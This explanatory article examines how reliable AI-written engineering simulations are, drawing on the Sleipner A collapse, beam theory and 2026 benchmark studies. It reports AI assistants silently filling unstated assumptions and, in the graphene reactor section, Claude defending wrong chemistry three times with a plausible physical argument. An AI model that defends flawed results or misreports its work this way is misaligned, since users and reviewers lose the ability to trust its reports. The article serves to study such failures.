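# How reliable are AI-generated engineering plans and simulations?

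## What makes an engineering plan or simulation right

Engineers use simulations to predict how a physical thing will behave before anyone builds it or relies on it, such as how far a floor will bend under a crowd, how hot a circuit board will run, or whether a spacecraft carries enough fuel to reach its orbit. They use these predictions to make designs (what to build, from what, how thick) and plans (what to do, in what order, with how much in reserve). AI systems now write simulations, designs and plans from requests in ordinary language, and the results often look like the work of a competent engineer. Judging how reliable they are first requires knowing what makes them right. Engineers had a fairly good answer to that well before language models existed, because they had already seen simulations that ran without error messages but gave badly wrong results.

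### What goes into a simulation

The finite element model is a common kind of simulation in structural work. The software divides a body into small pieces called elements, approximates the behaviour inside each element with a simple formula, and solves for all the elements at once.

To build a simulation, an engineer starts with the geometry, usually simplified by removing small holes and rounded corners. A long thin beam may be reduced to a line. The engineer then chooses the governing equations, which determine what kinds of behaviour the model can show. In linear elasticity, for instance, stress rises in proportion to strain without limit, so a concrete wall never cracks under any water pressure. Material values such as stiffness and density supply numbers for the equations. Boundary conditions describe what happens at the edges of the model, such as a support holding one face still or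 water pressing on another. If the problem changes over time, initial conditions describe the state at the start. The mesh divides the geometry into elements, and a finer mesh generally gives a more accurate answer but takes longer to compute. The solver is a program that converts all this into a large set of algebraic equations, finds the displacements at the corners of the elements, and calculates the stresses from them.

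NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) divides a model into three layers. The conceptual model is the set of simplifications and assumptions about the real system. The mathematical model is the equations, boundary values, initial conditions and data that describe the conceptual model. The computational model is the version that runs on a computer. The division is useful because a mistake in one layer carries into the next, so a program without bugs still gives a wrong answer if its equations are wrong.

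Language models can write solver input files because the files are text. A language model is a neural network trained on a very large body of text to produce text, including computer code. An agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a solver or a code runner, that acts in several steps. For example, it might write an input file, run the solver, read the error message and edit the file. The harness is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools, limits its actions and determines when its work is accepted. A crude harness might apply only a very weak test, accepting a simulation as soon as the solver finishes without an error.

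### Four questions to ask of any result

The weakest test of a simulation is whether it runs. This test does catch some mistakes, such as a structural model with no supports. A static solver will usually stop on that model because the body is free to drift away and the equations have no unique solution. But a finished run shows only that the program found a solution to the equations in the file.

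The output should also be coherent, meaning that its numbers, equations, text and drawings do not contradict one another. For example, the load in the written summary should match the load in the input file, and the forces at the supports should add up to the total load. A reviewer can check coherence without knowing anything about the real structure, which makes the check easy but limits the errors it can find.

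The output should also match the request. For a simulation file, this is called intent fidelity, the agreement between the physics the file encodes and the physics the user asked for. If an analyst asks how a plate heats up over an hour and gets its final steady temperature, the result is coherent but doesn't answer the question.

Last, the output must be true of the physical world within a stated accuracy, since no simulation is exactly true. An output is correct if it meets this condition and does what the user asked. A wrong result with no error message or other warning is a silent failure.

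The terms verification and validation cover much of what makes an engineering plan or simulation right. Verification is checking that the software implements and solves the equations correctly, which analysts do by comparing the model with problems that have known exact solutions and by refining the mesh until the answer stops changing. Validation is checking that the model represents the real system well enough for its intended use, which they do by comparing it with measurements. This sense of verification follows the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, whose definition SimTK's *Glossary and Definitions/verification* reproduces. NASA uses the word more widely, for compliance with any of the model's requirements and specifications. Under either definition, finishing a run does not by itself verify a model, since a solver can finish on a mesh that is far too coarse. A model can also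 be valid for one use and not for another. For example, a linear elastic model may predict how much a wall bends but be useless for predicting when it breaks.

### A beam with unstated ends

Suppose someone asks for the deflection and the peak bending moment of a 6 m steel beam that carries 10 kN on every metre of its length, and leaves out what holds the ends. (The bending moment measures how strongly the load tends to bend the beam at a given point.) For a slender elastic beam the governing equation is

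EI · d⁴v/dx⁴ = w

where v is the downward deflection at distance x along the beam, w is the load per metre, E is the stiffness of the steel, and I, the second moment of area, measures how well the shape of the cross-section resists bending. Solving for v means integrating four times, and each integration leaves an unknown constant. So the calculation cannot finish without four facts about the ends. Whoever does it, person or program, has to supply those facts, and if the request leaves them out they become a hidden assumption unless the answer states them: a condition the output relies on that neither the request nor the output states.

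The two textbook choices are a simple support and a fixed end. A simple support stops the end from moving down but lets it rotate freely, so the deflection and moment there are zero. A fixed end can neither move nor rotate, so the deflection and slope there are zero. The results below use L for the length and, as an example, E = 210 GPa and I = 8,000 cm⁴ (roughly a rolled steel I-section 300 mm deep).

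| | Simple supports | Fixed ends |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mid-span deflection | 5wL⁴/384EI = 10 mm | wL⁴/384EI = 2 mm |
| Peak moment | wL²/8 = 45 kNm, at mid-span | wL²/12 = 30 kNm, at the ends |
| Moment at the other place | 0 at the ends | wL²/24 = 15 kNm at mid-span |
| Shear force at each end | wL/2 = 30 kN | wL/2 = 30 kN |

Both columns are coherent. In each, the two end forces add up to the 60 kN load, and the sizes of the mid-span and end moments add up to wL²/8, as statics requires (45 plus 0 in one case, 15 plus 30 in the other). A solver would finish on either model, and refining the mesh would confirm either set of numbers. The request is underspecified, so several different models satisfy it equally well, including these two, whose deflections differ by a factor of five.

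Which column of figures is right depends on how the beam is actually connected. If it is held only by bolts through its thin web, its ends rotate almost freely. If the whole section is welded to a very stiff supporting column, its ends are close to fixed. Most real connections lie somewhere between. If a designer sizes the beam for 30 kNm but the supports turn out to be simple, the beam must carry 50% more moment and sags five times as far as calculated.

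Assuming simple supports gives the larger moment and deflection, so it is cautious for the beam but not for the column. A fixed end transfers a 30 kNm moment to the column, which the simple-support calculation takes as zero. The request also leaves other details unspecified, such as whether the 10 kN/m includes the beam's own weight, and some of these matter more than others.

The shear force in the bottom row of the table (the force tending to slide one slice of the beam past the next) is the only result that requires no assumption about rotation. By symmetry, each end carries half the load however it is held, so an engineer can calculate the shear force in one line.

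### Sleipner A

A finite element analysis of the Sleipner A platform miscalculated the shear in a wall that behaves much like this beam. The Norwegian state oil company Statoil was building the gas platform for the North Sea. Its concrete base was 110 m high and consisted of 24 hollow cells. On 23 August 1991, a crew was lowering the base into a fjord near Stavanger to prepare for fitting the deck when a wall broke and water poured into one of the shafts. The base sank in about 18 minutes and imploded on the way down. Lindberg recounts in *Sleipner A GBS*, a history for the Norwegian Petroleum Museum, that all 22 people on board got off unhurt.

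The wall was part of a tricell, a small triangular gap where three cells meet. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with water, which pressed on their walls while the cells behind stayed at lower pressure. Each wall therefore acted as a beam under a uniform load and was slender enough for ordinary beam theory to apply. Its ends joined the stiffer concrete of the corners.

The designers had divided the structure into 23,000 elements for the overall analysis. Statoil's investigators found that the computed shear forces in the area that failed were only 53% of the correct values, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (1991). A later reanalysis, *The Sleipner Incident* (2016) by NAFEMS, an international association for engineering simulation, puts the underestimate at about 45%, close to the 47% implied by Statoil's figure.

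The reanalysis also explains how the error arose. The designers modelled the whole base with one type of brick-shaped element, and the computers of the time could handle only a coarse mesh, with distorted elements near the corners of the tricells. Finite element software calculates stress at particular points inside each element. Under this kind of load, the shear stress at the central point equals the true average across the wall there if the element is an undistorted rectangle, but not if it is distorted. When NAFEMS ran a mesh of distorted elements like the original, the shear was wrong on the unsafe side, by about 48% at the section through that point and about 62% when taken as the shear at the end of the wall, where shear is greatest.

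A hand calculation avoids this problem. For a pressure of one unit on a simplified tricell wall, NAFEMS gives a shear of 2.5 N and an end moment of 2.083 Nm. These equal wL/2 and wL²/12 for a span of 5 m, the fixed-end formulas from the beam above. The shear is exact, but the moment is slightly too high because the real corner rotates a little. NAFEMS concludes that the wall needed no finite element analysis.

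The designers of the offshore platform were checking several thousand locations against several hundred load cases, and they relied on software to pick out the critical ones for checking by hand. *Failure of an Offshore Platform* (Collins, Vecchio and colleagues, 2000) explains why the software did not pick out the tricell walls, one of which later failed. The analysis had underestimated the shear on the wall, and a separate routine had overestimated the wall's strength, using the formulas of the 1977 Norwegian concrete code. Those formulas predicted failure at a water depth of 120 m. The wall actually failed at about 65 m, and a reanalysis at the University of Toronto, with a better model of how concrete fails in shear, predicted 62 m.

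The wall needed to carry 70 m of water safely, or 105 m with a safety factor of 1.5. It would have passed on the code's figure, so correct shear forces alone might not have saved it. Statoil's team reached a similar view for a different reason. They found that the design would have been wrong even with the right forces, because the joint needed its own detailed analysis and never got one. The usual account of Sleipner, that a bad mesh sank the platform, is therefore true but incomplete. The mesh was a failure of verification, since the equations of elasticity were adequate for finding the forces but the software solved them inaccurately. The strength formula was a failure of validation, since someone could have done the arithmetic perfectly and still got a wall that broke at little more than half the predicted depth.

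The output showed no sign of the errors. The designers trusted their precision enough to specify outer cell walls 490 mm thick rather than 500 mm. Collins and colleagues note that expensive and very formal quality assurance procedures did not detect the errors, and Statoil's investigators found that the project had made few independent evaluations of the analysis results.

Norwegian Contractors, the builder, later commissioned full-scale trials of eight test sections, which confirmed the causes, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018). Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million, including $180 million for the base. Because fixing the software would take too long, the engineers designed the replacement base by hand, using the slide-rule methods of the first such platforms. They had finished the design, and the builders had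 finished most of the base, before the new computer results were ready. The new base was joined to its deck in April 1993, and gas production began that August.

### Load-bearing assumptions

A load-bearing assumption is one whose failure would make the design or plan fail or force a major change to it. The Sleipner A design relied on at least two such assumptions. One was that the computed shear at the ends of the tricell walls was about right, and another was that the code's strength formula held for walls like these. For the beam, the assumption about the end supports is load-bearing if the sag matters, for instance because a brittle partition stands underneath.

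Finding such an assumption late usually costs more because other decisions already depend on it. If the engineer learns about the beam's supports before anyone orders steel, the correction is a different formula and perhaps a heavier section. Once the frame is standing, the correction requires new connections, or extra steel that has to fit around pipes and ceilings. Sleipner is an extreme case. The Toronto analyses showed that the tricell could have resisted about 20 m more water, roughly 85 m in total, if certain reinforcing bars had been half a metre longer, or if the stirrups (the bars that cross the thickness of the wall) had continued further up. Either change would have been trivial to make on a drawing and enough for the planned depth, though still short of the full safety margin.

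*Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle* (Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues, 2004) estimates how the cost of fixing a requirements mistake grows over the life of a large system such as a spacecraft or a military aircraft. If the fix costs 1 unit while the team is still writing requirements, it costs 3 to 8 units during design, 7 to 16 during manufacture, 21 to 78 during integration and testing, and 29 to more than 1,500 in operation. These are rough estimates. One of the three methods behind them used a hypothetical project, and the range for operation is too wide to show much more than that late fixes can be very expensive.

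There is also evidence against a general law that later fixes cost more. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (Menzies, Nichols and colleagues, 2016) examined 171 software projects and did not find that late fixes were consistently more expensive. A plausible reason for the difference from physical construction is that software can often be fixed by editing it, which is impossible with poured concrete. For things that people physically build, it seems safe to assume that later fixes cost more, but much less safe to rely on the multipliers for how much more.

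NASA's standard requires teams to record the assumptions behind a model, with the reasons for each and its consequences for the model's intended use, but teams can record only the assumptions they have noticed.

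## How unstated assumptions enter a model and spread

The beam's unstated end conditions were a small omission. A one- or two-sentence request for a whole simulation specifies only a few of the quantities the solver needs, and the language model fills in the rest.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) gives an example in which a user asked a language model for a finite element model of a cube under uniaxial compression, written as a script for Abaqus, a commercial finite element program. The request contained no numbers, but the language model immediately returned a complete script of 193 lines. Without input from the user, the script made the cube 10 mm wide, set the material to steel with a stiffness of 200,000 MPa, moved the top face down by 0.5 mm, and fixed the bottom face in all directions.

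Each choice is ordinary on its own, but the combination is unrealistic. Shortening a 10 mm cube by 0.5 mm is a strain of 5%, which at that stiffness means a stress of roughly 10,000 MPa. Structural steel yields at a few hundred MPa. Because the script treats the steel as linear elastic, the solver would return that stress without a warning. The fixed base is also doubtful, because a cube in uniaxial compression should be free to spread sideways. One short sentence left the geometry, material values, load, supports, units and even the choice of equations unspecified. Abaqus does not track units, so the "10.0" in the script means 10 mm only if every other number is in matching units.

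Lei and colleagues then repeated the request with a question stage added. The agent asked seven questions before building anything, about the edge length, material, load, supports, units, purpose of the analysis and gravity. Several questions included a guess, such as that the bottom face is fully fixed. The user could see and reject these guesses, so they were no longer hidden assumptions.

In *Human-in-the-Loop Decision Support and Visualization for LLM-Assisted Structural Simulations*, a master's thesis at the Politecnico di Torino, Yarmohamadi describes an assistant that must ask for every missing parameter of a beam problem and get the engineer's confirmation before the solver runs. It followed this rule in five test cases, including one that specified no cross-section and one with ambiguous units. But it handles only two kinds of beam, each with one kind of load, so the list of possible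 gaps is short and known in advance. An assistant that accepts any request has to identify what is missing without such a list.

### Whether models ask

AI models often don't ask the user for missing information. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), three models worked on office tasks with some of the information removed, and each had a tool for asking the user. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. On average, the questions came about halfway through the task, when earlier steps could already be based on a guess.

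In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026), models given all the information up front succeeded on 86 to 91% of database tasks and 64 to 88% of software tasks. When they had to decide whether to ask for what was missing, the best model succeeded on 38% of database tasks and 12% of software tasks. The models could do most of these tasks, so the drop came mainly from not recognising what they needed to ask. *AM-Bench* (2026) suggests that agents are especially likely to proceed when a constraint is missing. Agents whose instructions lacked a constraint failed to take a final action in only 2.9% of runs, and this kind of gap led to the most exposure of sensitive data.

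None of those are engineering tasks, but Somasekharan, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested simulation requests directly in *SCICONVBENCH*. They edited well-posed problems in fluid mechanics, solid mechanics, materials science and partial differential equations by hand into 1,142 flawed requests, about half with missing information and the rest with a contradiction. Each of five models could question a simulated user, played by another language model that knew the complete problem, before writing a final specification. The models were told to look for gaps and contradictions, which most users would not think to request.

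A case counted as resolved only if the final specification handled every planted flaw correctly and kept to the user's task. A stricter score also required the model to have raised each flaw with the user. On missing information, GPT-5.2 did best by the stricter score, with 52.7% of cases. (The paper's abstract gives that figure for fluid mechanics, but in the results no model reached 30% there.) On contradictions, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 82.7%, while GPT-5.2 managed 56.0%. Skill at spotting contradictions does not seem to go with skill at spotting missing information. A contradiction is visible in the text of the request, but noticing missing information requires knowing what should be there.

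The kind of gap also matters. For each kind, the table gives the share of missing items that the weakest and strongest of the five models asked about and got right.

| What the request left out | Weakest model | Strongest model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Units and magnitudes | 36% | 61% |
| Geometry | 41% | 55% |
| Governing physics | 24% | 54% |
| Boundary and initial conditions | 31% | 50% |
| Material properties | 24% | 45% |
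| Numerical and solver settings | 6% | 19% |

The bottom row is less alarming than it looks, because few users could specify a solver tolerance if asked. Still, the designers of Sleipner A relied on a misleading mesh, which was a numerical setting, and someone had to be responsible for choosing it.

Some final specifications were right even though the model had never raised the flaw. This gap between the two scores averaged 8.2 percentage points for missing information and 14.7 for contradictions. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.6 produced an acceptable specification for 31.5% of the contradictory requests on partial differential equations without settling any of them by asking a question. The benchmark counted a silent guess as unresolved if it differed from what the user wanted, so its rate of "silent resolution" leaves out the harmful guesses.

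One request asked for steady heat conduction in a slab but supplied the equation for heat that changes over time. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked for the slab's length and its two end temperatures, and each time the simulated user told it to make a reasonable assumption. Gemini then dropped the time term without comment and set the ends to 100 °C and 25 °C. Most engineers would probably read the request the same way. But a user who wanted to know how fast the slab warms up would have received the wrong calculation with no warning.

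The scores are somewhat uncertain because a language model assigned them. It agreed with a human expert in 71.2% of 80 cases on whether a flaw had been properly raised in conversation. Somasekharan and colleagues give no figures for human engineers on the same requests. All five models date from early 2026 or before, and newer ones may ask more questions.

Asking about unclear dimensions before generating a part seems to improve the result. In *Clarify Before You Draw*, Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied AI models that turn written descriptions into programs for generating 3D parts. Roughly half of their 2,469 test prompts had a missing or conflicting dimension. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the programs directly, 14.6% of the parts were invalid. The rest were valid solids, but some had a dimension the model had made up. When another instance of the same model asked questions first,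 invalid parts fell to 4.8% and the mean geometric error fell by 60%. A small model trained to ask questions, working with another trained to write the programs, did much better still.

This probably overstates the benefit in ordinary use. Yuan and colleagues kept only ambiguous prompts that made the geometry at least ten times worse, and their simulated user could always supply the right dimension. They also tested 100 parts for which people wrote the prompts and answers. Their trained questioner again had a much smaller mean error than Claude Sonnet 4.5, but 12.2% of parts were invalid with either.

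An AI may also fill the same gap in a brief differently each time. In *An Empirical Exploration of ChatGPT's Ability to Support Problem Formulation Tasks*, Ofsa and Topcu (2025) repeatedly gave ChatGPT-3.5 the brief for a crewed mission to the dwarf planet Ceres and asked who and what had a stake in it. On average it found about 7 of the 12 items on their list, and which ones it found varied from run to run. It was weakest on external systems and the environment. ChatGPT-3.5 is long out of date, so the study is useful mainly as an early warning about variability.

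### A graphene reactor built by a newcomer

These tests cover only a specification or a single part. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (Chiang and He, 2026) follows assumptions through the construction of a whole simulation and records where each error entered and how long it lasted.

The simulation modeled a furnace that grows graphene, a sheet of carbon one atom thick. Argon, hydrogen and a little methane flow through a tube 60 cm long at about a thousandth of atmospheric pressure. The gas enters at 300 K and the middle of the tube is at 1273 K. Methane breaks down on a piece of copper foil and leaves carbon behind, while hydrogen etches some of it away. The model therefore has to combine heat, gas flow, the transport of methane and the chemistry on the copper.

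The lead researcher had studied electrical engineering and knew some Python and C, but had taken no courses in fluid mechanics or heat transfer and had never used MOOSE, the open-source finite element software chosen for the job. The AI assistants GPT (version 5.4, later 5.5) and Claude (Opus 4.6) wrote the input files in April and May 2026.

Chiang and He compared three ways of building a simulation with AI. In direct prompting, the researcher asked for the complete simulation in a single prompt. In staged development, the researcher built the model in six stages, with the geometry and operating conditions but no literature. The third approach used the same stages and added four instructions from published work, such as that the methane equation must include the gas density.

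Before each stage, the researcher set a criterion that the result had to meet. A newcomer cannot judge a flow field by eye, so the criteria relied on hand calculations, conservation laws and known limits.

| Stage | What it adds | Criterion fixed in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Temperature | 300 K at both ends, 1273 K in the heated zone |
| 2 | Methane transport | No loss of methane while nothing reacts |
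| 3 | Gas flow | Speed at the centre of the tube is twice the inlet speed, within 1% |
| 4 | Heat and flow together | Gas speeds up in line with its fall in density |
| 5 | Methane in an expanding gas | Mass balances within 1%, and still no loss without reaction |
| 6 | Growth and etching on copper | Coverage stays between 0 and 1, methane balances within 0.3%, and switching off the reaction restores Stage 5 |

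Direct prompting never produced a simulation that converged with either assistant. The files combined incompatible physics modules, left out the terms that link one kind of physics to another, or used unsuitable solver settings. These failures produced error messages, although the messages were no help to a beginner. The silent failures appeared in the staged runs, which did converge.

Chiang and He sorted every failure that needed human correction into eight categories:

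| Category | An example from the study |
| --- | --- |
| Geometry | GPT swapped the directions along and across the tube |
| Missing physics | GPT left out the flow that carries methane down the tube |
| Software component mismatch | Both assistants passed the gas density to a component that does not accept it |
| Form of the equation | Both wrote methane transport as if the gas did not expand |
| Units and parameters | Claude entered the molar mass of carbon as 12 kg/mol instead of 0.012 |
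| Numerical stability | In a Claude run, graphene coverage rose above 100% |
| Coupling | Claude fixed methane at its inlet value where the model needed the local value |
| Confident misvalidation | Both defended a wrong result with a plausible physical argument |

### An inlet speed four times too high

Chiang and He use the term "silent drift" for an unchecked value or geometric assumption that passes from stage to stage. Their main example is the speed of the gas at the inlet. The flow controllers deliver 100.5 sccm in total, or standard cubic centimetres per minute. This is the volume the gas would fill at 0 °C and atmospheric pressure. At the reactor's pressure of 106.6 Pa and an inlet temperature of 300 K, the same gas takes up far more room:

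Volume flow = 100.5 cm³/min × (101,325 / 106.6) × (300 / 273) ≈ 0.00175 m³/s

Tube area = π × (0.0127 m)² ≈ 0.000507 m²

Inlet speed = 0.00175 / 0.000507 ≈ 3.45 m/s

At Stage 3 of the run without literature, GPT used an inlet gas speed of 14.6 m/s. Chiang and He do not explain this number, but repeating the calculation with the furnace temperature, 1273 K, in place of 300 K gives the same result. A likely explanation is that GPT calculated the gas speed in the hot zone and applied it at the cold inlet, though the only evidence for this is that one matching number.

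If so, an admissible value was assigned to the wrong region, which *Reliability by Architecture* (2026), a paper on simulation agents, lists among the common setup errors. With gas entering at 300 K, this error would put more than four times the real amount of gas through the reactor.

The stage criteria could not detect the error. Stage 3 compared the speed at the centre with the speed at the inlet, and the ratio is two whether the speeds are 29.2 and 14.6 or the correct 6.9 and 3.45. Stage 4 compared the rise in speed with the fall in density, and Stage 5 compared the mass going in with the mass coming out. All of these check one part of the model against another, so a model with every speed 4.2 times too high still passes. Finding the error required a number from outside the model, the setting on the flow controllers.

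The Stage 3 criterion may itself contain a hidden assumption. The factor of two holds for a round tube, but for fully developed flow in a flat two-dimensional cross-section the factor is 1.5. Chiang and He say they used a flat cross-section for all simulations. Some early attempts, however, used a rotationally symmetric model, for which two is correct.

The wrong speed was discovered at the sixteenth prompt of Stage 6. Chiang and He say this was thirteen prompts after it was introduced, but their stage counts imply more than 20, since Stage 4 alone took five.

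### A false summit

The study uses "false summit" to mean a simulation that converges and looks physically plausible but solves the wrong physics. In the clearest example, both assistants, working without literature, left the gas density out of the methane equation. The flow carries methane at a rate ρuY, where ρ is the density of the gas, u is its velocity and Y is the fraction of its mass that is methane. The correct equation therefore contains div(ρuY), where div means the net outflow from a small volume, but the assistants used div(uY).

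In a gas of constant density the difference is harmless. Here the gas expands about fourfold as it heats up, and the error works as follows:

- In steady flow no gas piles up anywhere, so div(ρu) = 0. If methane is evenly mixed, div(ρuY) = Y × div(ρu) = 0, and it stays evenly mixed.
- Without the density, the term for evenly mixed methane is Y × div(u). Expanding gas speeds up, so div(u) is not zero. In the heated zone it is about 100 per second.
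- The equation can then balance only if Y changes. With no diffusion at all, uY would have to stay constant along the tube, and Y would fall to 300/1273, or 24% of its inlet value, although no methane had reacted.

Real methane also disappears around the hot copper, which consumes it, so a newcomer who sees methane dip there in the model has good reason to think the chemistry is working.

The size of the false dip is less clear than the study's headline suggests, because the results section and the appendix differ. According to the results section, the run with div(uY) produced a dip of only about 0.7%, centred on the copper. The large false dip, in which methane fell to about 27% of its inlet value, came after an attempted repair that effectively removed the transport of methane by the flow. According to the appendix, div(uY) caused the whole 73% loss. A further workaround left a 4.4% error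 in the mass balance. The change in methane without reaction fell below 0.01% only after a switch to different MOOSE components, with ρY as the conserved quantity.

Switching off the reaction exposes this error, because any methane loss that remains cannot be real. The Stage 5 criterion already included this test, but it only required the change to be approximately zero, and someone could argue that 0.7% qualifies. The workflow that Chiang and He recommend at the end sets the limit at 0.01%.

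### Wrong chemistry, defended three times

The most troubling episode happened in a run with literature. At Stage 6, Claude had to model how graphene covers the copper. The coverage θ runs from 0 (bare) to 1 (full) and follows

dθ/dt = (J_dep − J_etch) / Γ

where J_dep is the rate of deposition, J_etch the rate of etching and Γ the amount of carbon in a full layer. Deposition must contain a factor that depends on (1 − θ), the share of copper still bare, so that growth slows as the surface fills up.

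Claude's first version left out both that factor and the etching. The surface filled up, but the methane did not measurably change. Claude attributed this to a low Damköhler number, which compares how fast a reaction runs with how fast the gas supplies it. The next revision had a reaction boundary that had no effect, a fixed methane value and a unit error, and Claude gave the same explanation. The third had an inverted density formula, and coverage reached 0.985 within half a second. When challenged, Claude defended the result with the same reasoning, elaborated on it, then reframed it and reached the same conclusion.

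A low Damköhler number can explain why the methane barely changes, but not why the surface fills in half a second. A slow reaction would, if anything, make such fast filling less likely. GPT used the same argument in both of its staged runs to explain why no methane was disappearing, but errors in the density and the units had nearly stopped the reaction. The argument fits both a reaction that is far too fast and one that is nearly absent, so it is not evidence for either.

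The third version had passed several of the usual tests. It converged, coverage stayed between 0 and 1, and mass balanced almost to the limit of the computer's precision, but none of the Stage 6 criteria covered the speed of growth. Dividing Γ by J_dep gives a rough estimate of how long the surface takes to fill. Chiang and He put it in the hundreds of seconds, about 200 times longer than the simulation showed, and the parameters they list for the final models give even longer times, from about 900 to 1,700 seconds. This one-line calculation would have exposed the problem, but the researcher instead found the errors by checking the equations and code by hand. The recommended workflow now includes the time check.

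### What the literature changed

Without literature, Stage 6 took by far the most prompts. The four instructions cut that number from 23 to 2 for GPT (91%) and from 11 to 4 for Claude (64%). Chiang and He describe the number of prompts in the earlier stages as essentially unchanged, although GPT's fell from 13 to 7. Claude's total number of exchanges still rose from 35 to between 40 and 45, because checking each result took longer.

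The assistants followed a constraint more reliably when it was stated as a direct requirement ("species transport must use...") than when it was given as background. Claude's first Stage 6 model left out etching, which appeared in the literature summary but which, according to the appendix, nobody had turned into a requirement.

When the assistants had literature to work from, the first input file for every stage converged on its first run, compared with about 52% for GPT and 85% for Claude without it. The researcher still had to make four to six major corrections with each assistant, so convergence did not show which results were right.

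Chiang and He claim that the instructions prevented all failures of geometry, missing physics and equation form in the stages they covered, but their own failure table does not fully support this. With literature, GPT left the copper out of its Stage 4 model, which was noticed because the expected double peak in gas speed around the copper was missing. Claude left the density out of the diffusion term at Stage 5. The missing chemistry at Stage 6 is another exception.

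The percentages come from one researcher, who worked on one reactor and also classified the failures. GPT changed version partway through Stage 6 of the run without literature. If the runs with literature came later, some of the saving reflects what the researcher had already learned. One of the four instructions was also the exact remedy for the methane error, so part of the saving came from knowing the answer beforehand. Chiang and He describe GPT as prone to silent drift and Claude as prone to defending its mistakes, but they base this contrast on very few runs. The individual errors are much firmer evidence, because anyone can check the equations and the arithmetic.

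Even the models that passed every stage contain choices nobody asked for. Given the same instructions, GPT based the deposition rate on the pressure of methane and Claude based it on its concentration. Those forms can be equivalent, but the assistants also used different activation energies, which set how strongly the rate depends on temperature: 68.7 kJ/mol for GPT and 154 kJ/mol for Claude. Both models balance mass almost perfectly at 1273 K, but by the standard Arrhenius formula, a furnace 100 K cooler would cut the deposition rate constant by about 42% in GPT's model and 71% in Claude's. Chiang and He did not calibrate either model against measured growth rates, so their study can't show which, if either, would be accurate for the cooler furnace.

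## Simulations that run but solve the wrong problem

The graphene study followed one newcomer and one reactor, so it shows how a wrong equation gets into a converged simulation but not how often. Three studies from 2026 measured that frequency by giving models tasks with known answers. Nearly all the requests stated everything the simulation needed, so most of the errors below come from models that had the right information but wrote something different into the simulation.

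### Why a solver accepts a wrong model

A solver reads the input file and stops if a name is misspelt, a required value is missing or a word appears where a number should be. It then guesses a solution, puts it into the equations in the file and calculates the residual, which is how far the equations are from balancing. The solver improves the guess until the residual is close to zero, then reports that it has converged.

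A solver calculates the residual from the equations in the file, so a small residual doesn't show that those equations match the user's request. The solver can often reach a small residual more easily with a wrong equation than with the right one, because leaving out a term tends to simplify the problem.

Some omissions have a built-in default. If the file for a heat or diffusion problem sets no boundary condition on one wall, the finite element method treats that wall as perfectly insulated, because omitting the boundary term is equivalent to setting the flow through the wall to zero. A file that omits a cooling condition therefore runs without an error message but treats a wall that should be cooled as insulated.

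Song, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Simulation Runs but Solves the Wrong Physics*, give five examples of silent failures, all based on a substance spreading through a rectangular plate with a round hole. The concentration c should follow

∂c/∂t − div(D grad c) = s

where D is the diffusivity (how readily the substance spreads) and s is the rate at which a source adds the substance or a sink removes it. Each example changes one part of the model.

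| Part of the model | What the user meant | What the file encodes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boundary condition | Nothing passes through the wall of the hole | The wall of the hole absorbs the substance |
| Source term | A source or sink acts inside the plate | No source or sink |
| Diffusivity | D varies from place to place | One value of D everywhere |
| Time formulation | The concentration changes over time | Only the steady state |
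| Initial condition | A given starting distribution | A different starting distribution |

All five simulations converge and produce plausible maps of the concentration. How much harm each error does depends on the question. A wrong starting distribution usually matters less over time, so it may barely affect the long-run result but make any estimate of how quickly the substance spreads unreliable.

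Song and colleagues constructed these five on purpose, but they also describe similar mistakes by language models. One model, asked how heat spreads through a steel rod over time, left out the time term. Another was supposed to simulate air cooling one side of a body but fixed that side at the air's temperature, which made the temperatures near it wrong by about 80 K. A third entered a thermal conductivity of 0.3 instead of 3. In a uniform rod with fixed temperatures at both ends, that last mistake makes the heat flow ten times too small but leaves the final temperatures correct, so a user who looked only at the temperature plot could not notice it.

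### Rebuilding the equation from the file

Song and colleagues look for these errors without running the simulation. Their method relies on a feature of MOOSE, the software from the graphene study. A MOOSE input file is largely a list of named objects, and each physics object adds one term to the equation or one condition at a boundary. For heat conduction the correspondence looks like this:

| Object in the file | What it contributes |
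| --- | --- |
| HeatConductionTimeDerivative | ρc ∂T/∂t, the heat stored as the temperature T changes |
| HeatConduction | −div(k grad T), the heat conducted away |
| HeatSource | −q, the heat generated inside the body |
| DirichletBC | A fixed temperature on one boundary |
| ConvectiveHeatFluxBC | A heat loss of h(T − T_air) on one boundary |

Setting the sum of the first three contributions to zero gives the heat equation. If the first object, the time derivative, is missing, the file encodes a steady problem, even if it is labeled as transient in the title or comments.

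The method has four steps:

1. An ordinary program reads the file and looks up each object in a table of this kind. It records the variable, the type of term and the coefficient. Objects that are not in the table go on a separate list and do not count towards the score.
2. The program collects the boundary conditions, initial conditions and material values, and notes whether the file asks for a steady or a time-dependent solution.
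3. It matches up the variables, since one file may use "T" for what another calls "temp". It does this by comparing which types of term act on each variable.
4. It compares the result with a reference description of the intended physics, one checkpoint at a time. A coefficient passes if it is within 10% of the reference.

No language model takes part in these steps, so the same file and reference always give the same result. The Intent Fidelity Score summarises the comparison:

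score = 1 − (total weight of the failed checkpoints) / (total weight of all checkpoints)

Suppose a user asks how a rod with a heater inside it warms up when one end is held at a fixed temperature and air cools the other. The weights below follow the paper's scale, but the list of checkpoints is simplified and made up for this example.

| Checkpoint | Illustrative weight |
| --- | --- |
| Time term | 4 |
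| Conduction term | 3 |
| Fixed temperature at the left end | 2 |
| Air cooling at the right end | 2 |
| Starting temperature | 2 |
| Value of the conductivity | 1 |
| Heat source | 0.7 |
| Total | 14.7 |

A file without the time term scores 1 − 4/14.7 = 0.73. A file that holds the right end at air temperature scores 1 − 2/14.7 = 0.86, and a file without the heater scores 1 − 0.7/14.7 = 0.95.

Song and colleagues count a file as good if it scores at least 0.85, so two of these three wrong files would pass. A file whose only error is one wrong type of boundary condition, with a weight of 2, also passes if the file's total weight exceeds about 13.3, so a large model can pass with a serious error that would make a small one fail.

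### Results on 220 requests

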